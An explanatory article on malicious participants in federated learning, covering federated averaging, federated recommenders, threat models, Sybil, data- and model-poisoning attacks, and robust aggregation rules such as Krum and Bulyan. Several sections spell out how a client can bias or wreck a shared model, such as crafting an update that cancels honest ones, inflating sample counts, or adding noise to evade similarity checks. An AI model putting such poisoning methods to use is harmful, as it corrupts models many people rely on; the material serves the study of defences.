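# Malicious participants in federated learning and their effect on shared models and recommendations

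## How federated learning builds one model from many devices

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that stay on separate devices or within separate organisations. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which combines the changes and sends out the improved model. A well-known use is next-word prediction on phone keyboards. Because every participant contributes to the model they all receive, one who departs from the procedure can make it worse for everyone or bias it toward an output of their choosing. Recommender systems, which rank films or products for each user, are a special case because a few accounts may supply most of what the model learns about an obscure item.

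The name "federated learning" comes from Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) described the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. The best data for improving a phone keyboard is what people type on it. Public text is a poor substitute, because people write differently in a chat than in an encyclopedia. Typed text also needs no separate labelling, since the next word a user types is the word the model should have predicted. But this text includes passwords, so the researchers left the data on the phones and sent the model there instead. In federated learning, a participating device or organisation is called a client, the shared model is the global model, and the change that a client sends in is its update.

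### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, often thousands of them. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives a template that covers most systems. The server first samples some of the currently eligible clients. A phone typically qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, so that training does not slow it or drain the battery. The server then sends each sampled client a training program and the current global model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters.

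The client runs that program on its own data. The program takes a small batch of examples, computes a loss that measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It finds that direction from the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter. After some passes over the local data, the client sends the server either the new parameters or their difference from the old ones. The server combines the updates that have arrived, often without waiting for the slowest clients, and starts the next round with a new sample of clients.

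The formula for combining updates is the aggregation rule. The standard one, federated averaging, is a weighted mean:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

Here $t$ numbers the rounds and $w_t$ stands for the parameters of the global model at the start of round $t$. $S_t$ is the set of clients that the server sampled, $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the list of parameters that client $k$ holds after training from $w_t$, and $n_k$ is the number of training examples on that client. The total $n$ counts examples on the sampled clients only, as Perifanis and Efraimidis (2021), in *Federated Neural Collaborative Filtering*, write it; the original pseudocode is looser on this point. If $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$ denotes the update of client $k$, the same rule reads

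$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

because the weights add up to one.

Suppose the model has a single parameter, currently 2.0, and three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples train it to 2.4, 1.8 and 2.1. Their updates are +0.4, −0.2 and +0.1. The mean of the updates, weighted by example count, is 0.04 − 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.04, so the new value is 2.04. The client with the fewest examples changed the parameter most, but its update had a weight of only 0.1. In the version that Perifanis and Efraimidis describe, each client reports its own example count to the server.

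Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks can produce a useful model if the networks start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two networks for recognising handwritten digits. The average performed badly when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters and trained on different data, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. In federated averaging, the server therefore starts every round by sending the same model to all sampled clients. The method needs fewer rounds of communication than a simpler scheme in which each client computes one gradient per round and does no further local training. On ten million social-media posts grouped by author, which gave over 500,000 simulated clients, a next-word model reached 10.5% accuracy in 35 rounds with federated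 averaging and 820 with the simpler scheme.

Real deployments can involve millions of phones. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that Google trained a Japanese language model for Gboard, its Android keyboard, in 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, 8.5 million contributed, each joining a little over two rounds on average. If all phones counted equally, each would have had a weight of about 0.015% in any round it joined.

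In Google's newer production system, described by Daly and colleagues, phones encrypt their training examples and upload them instead of training on them locally. The training runs inside trusted execution environments, which are server hardware whose contents the operator cannot read and whose software outsiders can check. Daly and colleagues still call this federated learning because they now define it by clients' control over their data rather than by where the computation happens. Research on malicious participants mostly assumes the older arrangement, in which the client computes the update.

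### Phones and institutions

Millions of phones and a group of four hospitals can use the same averaging formula for federated learning, but the two settings differ in most other ways. Avent and colleagues call the first setting cross-device and the second cross-silo.

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Phones and other small devices | Hospitals, banks, laboratories, regional data centres |
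| Typical number | Up to ten billion | 2 to 100 |
| Availability | A fraction at any time, with daily cycles | Almost always |
| Identity | The server cannot address a particular client | Each client has a name or address |
| Participation | Probably once per training task | Potentially every round |

Hospitals have used the cross-silo form to train models on medical records, and banks have used it to train fraud detectors on payments, because law or confidentiality stops them from pooling the data. National laboratories have a similar problem with classified and proprietary data. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes how four US Department of Energy supercomputers together fine-tuned a language model with seven billion parameters on chemistry tasks. The researchers divided the tasks by speciality, giving one site reaction chemistry and another the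 prediction of molecular properties. Over eight rounds, the global model's loss on test data fell from 1.39 to 0.37 and was consistently lower than that of any site's own model.

With four sites and equal amounts of data, each site contributes a quarter of the average. A single site therefore has far more influence than one phone in a cohort of 6,500, though the other sites know who it is.

### Why honest updates differ

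Unlike the chemistry sites, which differed by design, phones differ because their users do. *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* (2020) gives the example of a keyboard that should suggest the next word after a user types "I live in the state of". The right word is "Ohio" for a user in Ohio and "Texas" for a user in Texas. Both phones train honestly on what their owners typed. The first phone's update raises the probability of "Ohio" after those words and lowers that of "Texas", while the second phone's update does the reverse, so the average is a compromise that matches neither.

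Researchers call such differences between honest clients' data heterogeneity, and they call the data non-IID, meaning not independent and identically distributed. Client $i$ draws its examples, each an input $x$ with a correct answer $y$, from a distribution $P_i(x, y)$, and heterogeneity means that $P_i \neq P_j$ for at least some pairs of clients. In the Ohio case, the same input has different correct answers for different clients. Avent and colleagues list several other kinds of heterogeneity. Some emoji are common in one demographic and absent from another, people form the same letters with different strokes, and some clients hold far more data than the rest. The clients available at any given hour also come disproportionately from one band of longitudes, because phones tend to charge at night.

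How uneven data across clients affects training speed depends on the task. McMahan and colleagues divided images of handwritten digits so that most clients had examples of only two digits. Federated averaging then took 173 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, compared with 18 when they shuffled the images first. On the plays of Shakespeare, with each speaking role as a client, uneven data instead sped up training, which took 41 rounds with the natural division by role and 192 with the lines shuffled evenly. They guessed that a few roles with very many lines made long local training especially valuable. No client misbehaved in either experiment, so an update that differs sharply from the others is weak evidence of misconduct.

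### Federated recommenders

Nowhere are clients more individual than in a recommender, where each one usually holds the history of a single person. The common approach, collaborative filtering, predicts what someone will like from the pattern of who has watched, bought or clicked on what. It represents every user and every item by a short list of numbers, called an embedding. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations*, set out the basic federated version. The user's embedding $\mathbf{u}_i$ never leaves the device. The item embeddings $\mathbf{v}_j$ belong to the global model, and all clients share them. In the simplest design the predicted score of item $j$ for user $i$ is the dot product

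$$\hat{x}_{ij} = \mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_j$$

which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. In the other common design a small neural network takes both embeddings as input and produces the score, and the weights of that network then also belong to the global model. Either way the device ranks the items that its user has not yet interacted with and shows the top $K$.

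A training round follows the pattern described above. The client labels the items in its history 1 and a sample of other items 0, then computes how to change the model so that its predictions fit those labels better. It updates its user embedding privately and uploads only the gradients for the shared parts. An item embedding changes only when a client selected for the round has that item in its training data. Perifanis and Efraimidis found that a recommender trained this way, with a scoring network and an averaging step adapted to these partial updates, gave recommendations comparable in quality to those of the same model trained centrally.

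In the dot-product design, suppose an honest client turns the score into a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma$, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and uses the usual log loss. The gradient with respect to the item embedding is then $(\sigma(\mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_j) - x_{ij})\,\mathbf{u}_i$, where $x_{ij}$ is the label. If the user has interacted with the item, $x_{ij} = 1$ and the term in parentheses is negative, so a step against the gradient moves the item's embedding toward the user's, while for an item labelled 0 the step moves it away. Over many rounds, item embeddings tend to move toward those of the users who like them.

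A two-dimensional example shows how shifting one embedding affects a ranking. The user's embedding is (1, 0.5), film A's is (0.8, 0.2), and film B's is (0.3, 0.6).

- Film A scores 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9.
- Film B scores 1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

The device recommends A. Suppose a round of training moves B's embedding by (0.4, 0.1), to (0.7, 0.7). B's score becomes 0.7 + 0.35 = 1.05, and B overtakes A, although nothing on the user's device has changed and A's embedding has not moved. B's score rose by the dot product of the user's embedding and the shift, 1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. This calculation applies to every user, because they all share the same embedding of B. For a user at (−0.5, 1), the shift lowers B's score by 0.1. Anyone who wants to promote B to many users at once therefore needs to shift it in a direction that raises its score for most of them, but their embeddings are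 private.

In some federated recommenders, the clients are companies instead of individuals. *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (Mi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes federations in which each client is a platform with many users' histories. The model is still divided into a private part and a shared part.

### What the server can see

When McMahan and colleagues introduced federated learning, they listed clients that "send corrupted updates" among the practical issues of a deployed system, but left them outside the scope of their work. Corrupted updates are hard to deal with because the server cannot see the data or the computation behind them. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the clients' datasets "uninspectable", and the training runs on the clients' own devices. Some systems also use secure aggregation,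 a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Even when the server can see individual updates, a gradient computed from a real viewing history has the same format as a list of made-up numbers. The server could tell them apart by repeating the client's training and comparing the results, but this would require the client's data, which federated learning is designed to keep on the client's device.

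## What makes a participant malicious and where it can deviate

A malicious client departs from the training protocol, or chooses its inputs, in order to harm or bias the global model. It may send made-up updates to the server or feed false data to a training program that runs correctly. The definition includes the client's aim because several kinds of client without this aim send updates that look just as odd.

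A faulty device is the most common of these. Avent and colleagues give the example of a bug in the software that prepares training data, which might invert the pixels of every image or run words together. In a data centre, an engineer would find the bug by looking at the data, but nobody at the server can look at the data on a phone. Other faults are smaller, such as a blurry camera or an accidental tap on "not relevant". Avent and colleagues expect such faults to do less damage than attacks but to happen more often.

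A free rider wants the finished model, or a payment for taking part, without doing the work. It may return the global model unchanged, which is an update of zero. In the earlier example, honest updates from three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples moved a parameter from 2.0 to 2.04. If the largest client sends zero and still reports 600 examples, the parameter falls to 1.98 instead. Li and colleagues count such "promise breaking" as an attack because they define attacks as any misbehaviour that may harm the model or someone's privacy. Under the narrower definition, the free rider is selfish but not malicious, since the damage is a side effect.

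An "honest but curious" client trains as instructed but studies everything the server sends it to try to learn about other people's data. It threatens the other clients' privacy but does not corrupt the shared model.

The last kind of participant to distinguish from a malicious one is an honest client with rare data, such as a phone whose owner types in a regional dialect. Avent and colleagues warn that a server that discards unusual updates may mistake such users for noise. Their presence also helps attackers. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, describes how attackers can exploit the skewed updates that uneven data produces.

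### Why researchers say "Byzantine"

Much of the literature uses the term "Byzantine clients" for clients that may send anything, whether through fault or malice. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982, reprinted 2019), in which generals surrounding a city must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them may be traitors. The traitors stand for "malfunctioning components that give conflicting information" to different parts of a computer system. Lamport writes in his note on the paper that the generals were originally Albanian, and that he chose an empire with no surviving citizens to avoid causing offense after Jack Goldberg pointed out that there were Albanians outside Albania.

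A broken circuit can report different values to different neighbours, just as a malicious participant can. A proof that a system survives every possible message from a bad component therefore holds whatever the reason for the bad behaviour. In federated learning, a guarantee against Byzantine clients likewise covers both broken phones and hostile ones. Such a guarantee has to assume the worst case, and Avent and colleagues note that a defender may do better against opponents who cannot send arbitrary values.

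In the Byzantine generals problem, generals who exchange unsigned messages can agree only if more than two thirds of them are loyal. That limit applies to equals who must reach agreement without a trusted centre, so it does not carry over to ordinary federated learning, where each client sends one update to one server. There, the number of malicious clients the system can tolerate depends on the aggregation rule.

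### Hard cases

Whether a client breaks the protocol and whether it is malicious are separate questions, as some disputed cases show.

| Case | Training procedure | Inputs | Malicious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user types gibberish to spoil a keyboard model in protest | Follows it | Dishonest | Yes |
| A user alters the app so that it adds noise to each update in protest | Breaks it | Honest | Yes, if the aim is a worse model |
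| Fans agree to rate a film that they have all seen and liked | Follows it | Honest | No |
| A seller poses as a customer and rates its own product | Follows it | Dishonest | Yes |
| Malware on a phone alters the updates without the owner's knowledge | Breaks it | Honest | The client is, the owner is not |

The protester's noise is malicious only because it is meant to harm the model. Another user who added the same noise to hide an embarrassing history would be closer to a faulty client. Noise can even be part of the protocol. Under local differential privacy, which Avent and colleagues describe, every client randomises its data before sharing it, so that the server can infer little about any one person. "Malicious" is a technical label here, and the protester may have a good cause.

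The fans are the hardest case to classify. They want to promote the film, and a client that chooses its inputs to bias the model is malicious by definition. But each of their ratings is truthful. The campaign changes who rates the film, much as an advertisement would, and the model then overestimates the film's appeal to everyone else. It seems right to count the fans as honest as long as they report only their own tastes, once each. Fans who rate films they have not seen, or who open second accounts, are malicious, though the server may be unable to tell them apart from the others.

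The seller needs no technical skill, since an ordinary account on an ordinary phone is enough. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019), which describes Google's production system for Android phones, lists "content farms using uncompromised phones to steer a model" as a concern that the system's design does not address.

Avent and colleagues define the actor behind a client as whoever has root access, meaning full control of the device's software, whether by design or by breaking in. The attacker behind the infected phone is therefore the malware's operator. This client is difficult for a defender to handle because it belongs to a real person with a plausible history, and banning it punishes a victim.

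### Where a client can deviate during a round

**Identity and registration.** A federation has to admit its clients before the first round, and one attacker may register many times under false identities, known as Sybils. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) gave each of ten honest clients images of a different handwritten digit, then added Sybils that held images of 1s labelled as 7s. With one Sybil, the global model classified 35.9% of the 1s as 7s, and with two it misclassified 96.2% of them that way. Accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. The extreme division of the data explains much of this, because a single honest client held all the correctly labelled 1s and two Sybils outweighed it. In general, the attacker has to outweigh the honest clients that hold data on the targeted subject, and they may be a small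 part of the federation.

Sybils can be easy to create; *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) points out that one laptop can imitate many Android phones. Google wants phones to take part anonymously, so its server cannot check users' identities. Bonawitz and colleagues instead rely on remote attestation, in which the device supplies evidence that it and the app are genuine. This makes imitation phones harder to use but does not stop someone from using a hundred real ones. A federation of hospitals can verify its members, but a verified hospital can still send a bad update.

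**Availability for sampling.** The server can choose only among clients that offer themselves. In the system of Bonawitz and colleagues, tens of thousands of phones may check in during a given period, and the server picks a few hundred at random. An honest phone checks in only when it is eligible to train, and it tries to respect the server's suggestion of when to come back. A modified one can ignore all of this. Let $p$ be the malicious fraction, the share of all clients that the attacker controls, and let $a_m$ and $a_h$ be the probabilities that a malicious and an honest client are available at a given moment. The expected malicious share of a large random sample is then about

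$$\frac{p\,a_m}{p\,a_m + (1-p)\,a_h}$$

If an attacker controls 1% of clients and keeps them always available, while honest phones are available a tenth of the time, the attacker's share of available clients is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099), or about 9%. The attacker could increase this share by checking in at hours when few honest phones do. The server can limit how often a device takes part, but it must recognise the device to do so, which is hard to reconcile with anonymity. Where clients bid for a place, as Li and colleagues describe, a client may also exaggerate its data or its computing power, though the server can test the computing power.

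**Data and labels.** A client can invent examples, delete them or attach wrong labels, and train on the result without modifying the software. The server cannot inspect the examples, and attestation of the app does not verify what the user typed into it. Avent and colleagues suggest that a phone might one day attest that its update came from pictures taken by its own camera. That would rule out files copied from elsewhere, but a user could still point the camera at a misleading scene.

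**Local objective and number of steps.** The server specifies which loss to minimise and how long to train. A client with altered software can minimise a different loss or train for longer than instructed, which usually makes its update larger. The server sees only the resulting update. In principle it could require proof of the computation, either from trusted hardware on the device or through a zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographically proves a statement without revealing the private data behind it. Avent and colleagues caution that hardware attestation typically proves which program ran, and that somebody still has to show that the program does what it should. Google's newer system trains on encrypted examples inside trusted server hardware, so a malicious phone has no local objective or update to falsify, but it can still supply false data.

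**Reported sample count.** Federated averaging weights each update by the number of examples the client reports. Fung and colleagues note that a client can easily inflate this number by generating more data or duplicating what it has. In the three-client example, if the smallest client reports 10,000 examples instead of 100, its weight rises from 0.1 to about 0.92, and the new parameter is 2.37 instead of 2.04. The server can cap the count, or ignore it and weight all clients equally, which gives 2.10. Equal weighting removes the reason to inflate the count but increases the reward for registering Sybils. A cryptographic proof that the count is within an allowed range would limit how much a client could exaggerate, but it wouldn't reveal whether the client had done so.

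A client that controls its software can skip training and send any list of numbers of the right length as its update. The server can reject malformed entries, limit the overall size of an update and compare it with the others. These checks restrict what a client can send, but they cannot establish that the numbers came from real data. Under secure aggregation, the server can read only the sum of the updates, so it cannot compare them. Someone could also try to replace an honest update on its way to the server, so Bonawitz and colleagues encrypt all network traffic.

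**Collusion.** Malicious clients that act together can divide a large change among themselves so that no single update stands out. Avent and colleagues distinguish collusion within a round from collusion across rounds, in which earlier participants pass on what they learned to later ones. The server can look for clients that resemble each other too closely. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested this defence with simulated hospitals. When the Sybils' updates all pointed in exactly the same direction, the defence gave them no weight. The model's AUC, a score for ranking positive cases above negative ones on which 1 is perfect, was 0.888 even when Sybils made up 60% of participants, compared with 0.889 with no attack. The result reversed when each Sybil added its own random noise, because the Sybils then resembled each other less than the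 honest hospitals, whose updates shared a real clinical signal. A similarity check might also penalise the sincere film fans for resembling each other.

### Goals, knowledge, control and timing

An experiment on malicious clients has to specify what the attacker wants, knows and controls, and when the attacker can act. These assumptions form the experiment's threat model, and a defence that works under one threat model may fail under another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a common vocabulary for these assumptions in its report AI 100-2. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

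NIST recognises three goals for attacks on predictive models. An availability breakdown makes the system useless or unreliable for everyone, and most papers on federated learning call this an untargeted attack. An integrity violation makes the model produce outputs that suit the attacker. This category includes product promotion in recommenders and targeted attacks such as backdoors, which act only on inputs the attacker has chosen. A privacy compromise extracts information, which is the curious client's goal. Vassilev and colleagues observe that ordinary performance measures usually reveal an availability attack because accuracy visibly drops. A change to a few outputs may barely affect those measures.

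Targeted and untargeted attacks are not sharply distinct. Avent and colleagues describe an attack that lowers accuracy for everyone except one group of clients, which starts to look targeted. Conversely, an attack that targets a feature present in every example is in effect untargeted.

Terms for the attacker's knowledge cause more confusion. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system, including the training data, and a black-box attacker as one who knows little or nothing about how it works. A federated client is normally between the two, or gray-box, because it receives the model's parameters but not the other clients' data. Yet *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) describes attackers as having "whitebox knowledge of the global model" while assuming that they have no access to honest clients and do not know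 the aggregation rule. Under NIST's definitions, these attackers would be gray-box.

Knowledge of the other updates and of the aggregation rule matters most for a federated attack. *Covert Model Poisoning Against Federated Learning* (2021) defines three levels of attacker knowledge. With full knowledge, the attacker sees every client's data and local model and knows the aggregation rule. With partial knowledge, the attacker knows the rule and the global model but sees data and local models only from the clients it controls. An attacker with "no knowledge" does not know the aggregation rule but may still have the global model. Full knowledge is a useful worst case for testing a defence, but few real attackers would have it.

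Even an attacker who sees nothing but the global model learns something about the honest clients. Under plain federated averaging, a client $k$ that sees the model before and after a round can subtract its own contribution:

$$\sum_{j \neq k} \frac{n_j}{n}\,\Delta_j = (w_{t+1} - w_t) - \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

A participant that knows its own weight $n_k/n$ can subtract its weighted update from the aggregate to get the combined contribution of everyone else. In a federation of two hospitals, this gives one hospital the other's exact update. Among thousands of phones, it gives only an average, which still shows roughly what an ordinary update looks like.

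An attacker's control includes both how many clients it has and what it can do with each. NIST's list of attacker capabilities includes control of training data and control of the model, and Vassilev and colleagues classify sending malicious federated updates as model control. It also matters whether the attacker has invented its clients or taken over real ones. The attacker can use the genuine data on a compromised phone to compute a realistic update, but an invented phone has no such data. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026) adds an attacker who controls the server and can change client weights or send different models to different clients. This is a separate problem because checks run by the server can't protect against an attacker who controls it.

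These assumptions vary across the threat models of four studies. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) uses the narrowest model. It limits the attacker to one client and gives all clients similar data, which makes a false update easier to spot.

| Work | Goal | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* | Targeted | One client, no collusion | Part of the training data and extra examples of the same kind |
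| Fung and colleagues | Targeted | Any number of colluding Sybils | Global model, but no individual honest update |
| *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* | Untargeted | Invented clients | Global model, but no genuine client's data or local model |
| *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* | Untargeted | A small share of compromised clients | Global model, but not the aggregation rule |

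All the attacks considered here occur during training, unlike those that feed misleading inputs to a finished model. When a malicious client can attack depends on how often it takes part. In a federation of phones, a client may join once or twice and never see the effect of its update. A hospital that joins every round can watch how the global model responds and adapt its attack. Li and colleagues describe an "on-off" attacker that behaves well until the defence rates it as trustworthy, attacks for a while, and then behaves well again to recover its reputation. This strategy requires the client to participate repeatedly and the server to keep a record of each client's behaviour.

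### Data poisoning and model poisoning

Data poisoning corrupts a client's training data but leaves the training procedure intact. Model poisoning replaces the client's honest update with a crafted one, so a model poisoner can send any update that poisoned data would produce. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is strictly stronger, but they knew of no formal statement of this and left open how closely poisoned data can imitate a crafted update.

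A recommender shows why a participant is more constrained when it can alter only its data. In the dot-product design, an item's gradient is the user's embedding multiplied by the gap between the predicted probability and the label. For the earlier user at (1, 0.5) and film B at (0.3, 0.6), the predicted probability is about 0.65.

- With the label 1, the gradient is about (−0.35, −0.18), and the film moves toward the user.
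- With the false label 0, it is about (0.65, 0.32), and the film moves away.

The user can choose the label, but this only pushes the film forwards or backwards along the user's own embedding. The size of the push is also limited, because the gap always lies between −1 and 1. A model poisoner can upload any pair of numbers, such as (−40, 10). A data poisoner can do more over many rounds, because a false history gradually changes the user's embedding too, but still has to work through the training program.

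Data poisoning makes up for this because far more people can attempt it, since it doesn't require control of the device's software. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* therefore treats 5% of clients as a realistic upper limit for data poisoning and 1% for model poisoning. It also assumes that data poisoners cannot collude effectively, because the attacker has too little access to the clients to coordinate them. That assumption is more plausible when an attacker plants malware samples on strangers' machines than when a seller controls fifty accounts.

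Whether an attacker poisons its training data or crafts its update directly also decides which defences can help. Proof that a phone ran the correct training program would stop a crafted update but not poisoned data, because a data poisoner does run the correct program. The real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list were data poisoning, though in systems that learned centrally. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day by talking to it, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and someone submitted altered ransomware samples to the scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify the whole family.

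## Robust alternatives to averaging and what they guarantee

Under federated averaging, a single malicious client can set the result of a round to any value. Suppose that $n$ clients (here $n$ counts clients, not examples) have equal weight and that the attacker wants the average update to equal $U$. The malicious client sends

$$\Delta_n = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\Delta_i$$

and the honest updates cancel out. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that the same trick works against any rule that adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights. A small weight only forces the attacker to send larger numbers. To hit an exact target the attacker must know the sum of the honest updates, but an attacker who just wants to wreck the model can skip this and send something enormous.

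If nine honest clients send updates to one parameter that run from 0.8 to 1.2 in steps of 0.05, the mean is 1. A tenth client that sends −9 lowers the mean to 0, and the parameter stops moving. An attacker who wanted a mean of 5 would send 41. With the −9, the median of the ten values is 0.975, halfway between the fifth and the sixth. The server gets the same result if it drops the largest and smallest values and averages the other eight. Neither result is exactly 1, because the malicious client still counts as one low value, but sending −9,000 would not have moved either of them further.

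The breakdown point of an aggregation rule is the share of corrupted inputs above which an attacker can force an arbitrary result. The mean has a breakdown point of zero. No rule can have one above one half, because when half the clients are corrupted, the server cannot tell which half is honest.

### How the rules work

An update usually has thousands or millions of entries. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each entry separately. As long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious, every entry of the result lies within the range of the honest values. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean, as *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) defines it, is

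$$u_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)n}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{U}_k} x$$

where $\mathcal{U}_k$ contains the clients' values for entry $k$ after the server has removed the largest and the smallest fraction $\beta$. The server has to choose $\beta$ at least as large as the malicious share. An analysis of both rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gave the trimmed mean a better error rate, while the median needed weaker assumptions about the honest data.

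Aggregating each entry separately can lose information. If three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which discards all three contributions. Something similar can happen in recommenders, where few clients send a gradient for any one item.

Krum avoids this by selecting one client's whole update. The obvious way to select is to take the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two colluding clients can defeat that. One sends an enormous update, which drags the centre of all the updates far away, and the other sends that centre. Blanchard and colleagues therefore count only near neighbours. If $f$ is the number of malicious clients the server prepares for, each update gets the score

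$$s(i) = \sum_{i \to j} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

where the sum runs over the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$, and the lowest score wins. In the ten-client example with $f = 1$, the updates 0.95, 1.0 and 1.05 tie at 0.11, so the client with the lowest number wins, while −9 scores about 693. A malicious update can win only by lying close to honest ones.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum works if $2f + 2 < n$, but they assumed that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, which rules out heterogeneity. Their proof also requires the true gradient to be longer than the typical noise in an honest update times a factor that grows with $n$ and $f$. This factor is 4.8 for ten clients with one malicious, and 36 for 100 clients with 20 malicious. The condition gets harder to meet near the end of training because gradients shrink. Larger batches help by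 reducing the noise. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) slightly adapts Krum so that it tolerates any number of malicious clients below $n/2$.

In a model with many parameters, an update can be close to the honest ones overall and still be far off in a single entry. Bulyan addresses this in two steps, which *FedGraM* (2025) sets out. The server first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly, each time moving one update into a selection, until it has selected $n-2f$. Then, for each entry $k$, it averages the $n-4f$ selected values closest to their median:

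$$G_k = \frac{1}{n-4f}\sum_{X \in M_k} X_k$$

where $M_k$ is the set of updates that supply those values. In the example the server would select eight updates and average six values, so −9 could not enter the average even if it had somehow got into the selection. Bulyan pays for this with a lower breakdown point. It requires $n \geq 4f+3$, according to *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), which means that just under a quarter of the clients can be malicious. When it uses Krum for the selection, it also depends on Krum's assumptions about honest updates.

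The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$\arg\min_{v} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert v - \Delta_i \rVert$$

The distances are not squared, so a distant outlier pulls no harder than a near one, and an attacker needs half of the clients to drag the point arbitrarily far. For the three clients above, the geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the mean. No closed formula exists for it. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) approximates it with a smoothed version of Weiszfeld's algorithm, which computes a series of weighted averages. With equal client weights, each step is, as *FedSECA* (2024) writes it,

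$$v^{(r+1)} = \frac{\sum_i \beta_i \Delta_i}{\sum_i \beta_i}, \qquad \beta_i = \frac{1}{\max(\varepsilon, \lVert v^{(r)} - \Delta_i \rVert)}$$

where the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. In the ten-client example, a single step takes the estimate from the mean of 0 to 0.86.

Norm clipping keeps the average but shortens any update whose length exceeds a limit $\tau$, replacing $\Delta_i$ with $\Delta_i \min(1, \tau/\lVert\Delta_i\rVert)$. With a limit of 1.2, the −9 becomes −1.2 and the mean is 0.78. The result can never be longer than $\tau$, so clipping has no breakdown point in the strict sense, although a malicious majority would still choose the direction. The server also has to know roughly how long honest updates are. Centred clipping measures length from a guess $v$ of the honest mean, such as the previous round's result:

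$$v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\Delta_i - v)\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

With $v = 1$ and $\tau = 0.2$ this gives 0.98, which is closer to the honest mean than the other results, but only because the guess was perfect.

### Comparing the rules

A rule that cannot be driven to infinity may still be inaccurate. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, therefore bound the distance between a rule's output $F$ and the honest mean. A rule has robustness coefficient $\kappa$ if, for every set $S$ of $n-f$ updates with mean $\bar\Delta_S$,

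$$\lVert F - \bar\Delta_S \rVert^2 \leq \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\lVert \Delta_i - \bar\Delta_S\rVert^2$$

$S$ is the set of honest clients, and the inequality must hold for every possible $S$ because the server does not know which clients are honest. No rule can have a coefficient below $r = f/(n-2f)$. The last column of the table leaves out constant factors.

| Rule | Malicious clients tolerated | Out of 100 | Coefficient $\kappa$ |
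|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | None | 0 | Unbounded |
| Coordinate-wise median | $f < n/2$ | 49 | $(1+r)^2$ |
| Trimmed mean, removing $f$ values at each end | $f < n/2$ | 49 | $r(1+r)$ |
| Krum, original form | $f < (n-2)/2$ | 48 | $1+r$ |
| Geometric median | $f < n/2$ | 49 | $(1+r)^2$ |
| Bulyan | $f \leq (n-3)/4$ | 24 | |
| Centred clipping | $f \leq n/10$ in the proof | 10 | |

As the number of malicious clients falls toward zero, so does $r$, and with it the trimmed mean's coefficient. The coefficients of the median, Krum and the geometric median approach a nonzero constant instead. These three rules can therefore differ from the mean of the honest clients' updates even when no client is malicious.

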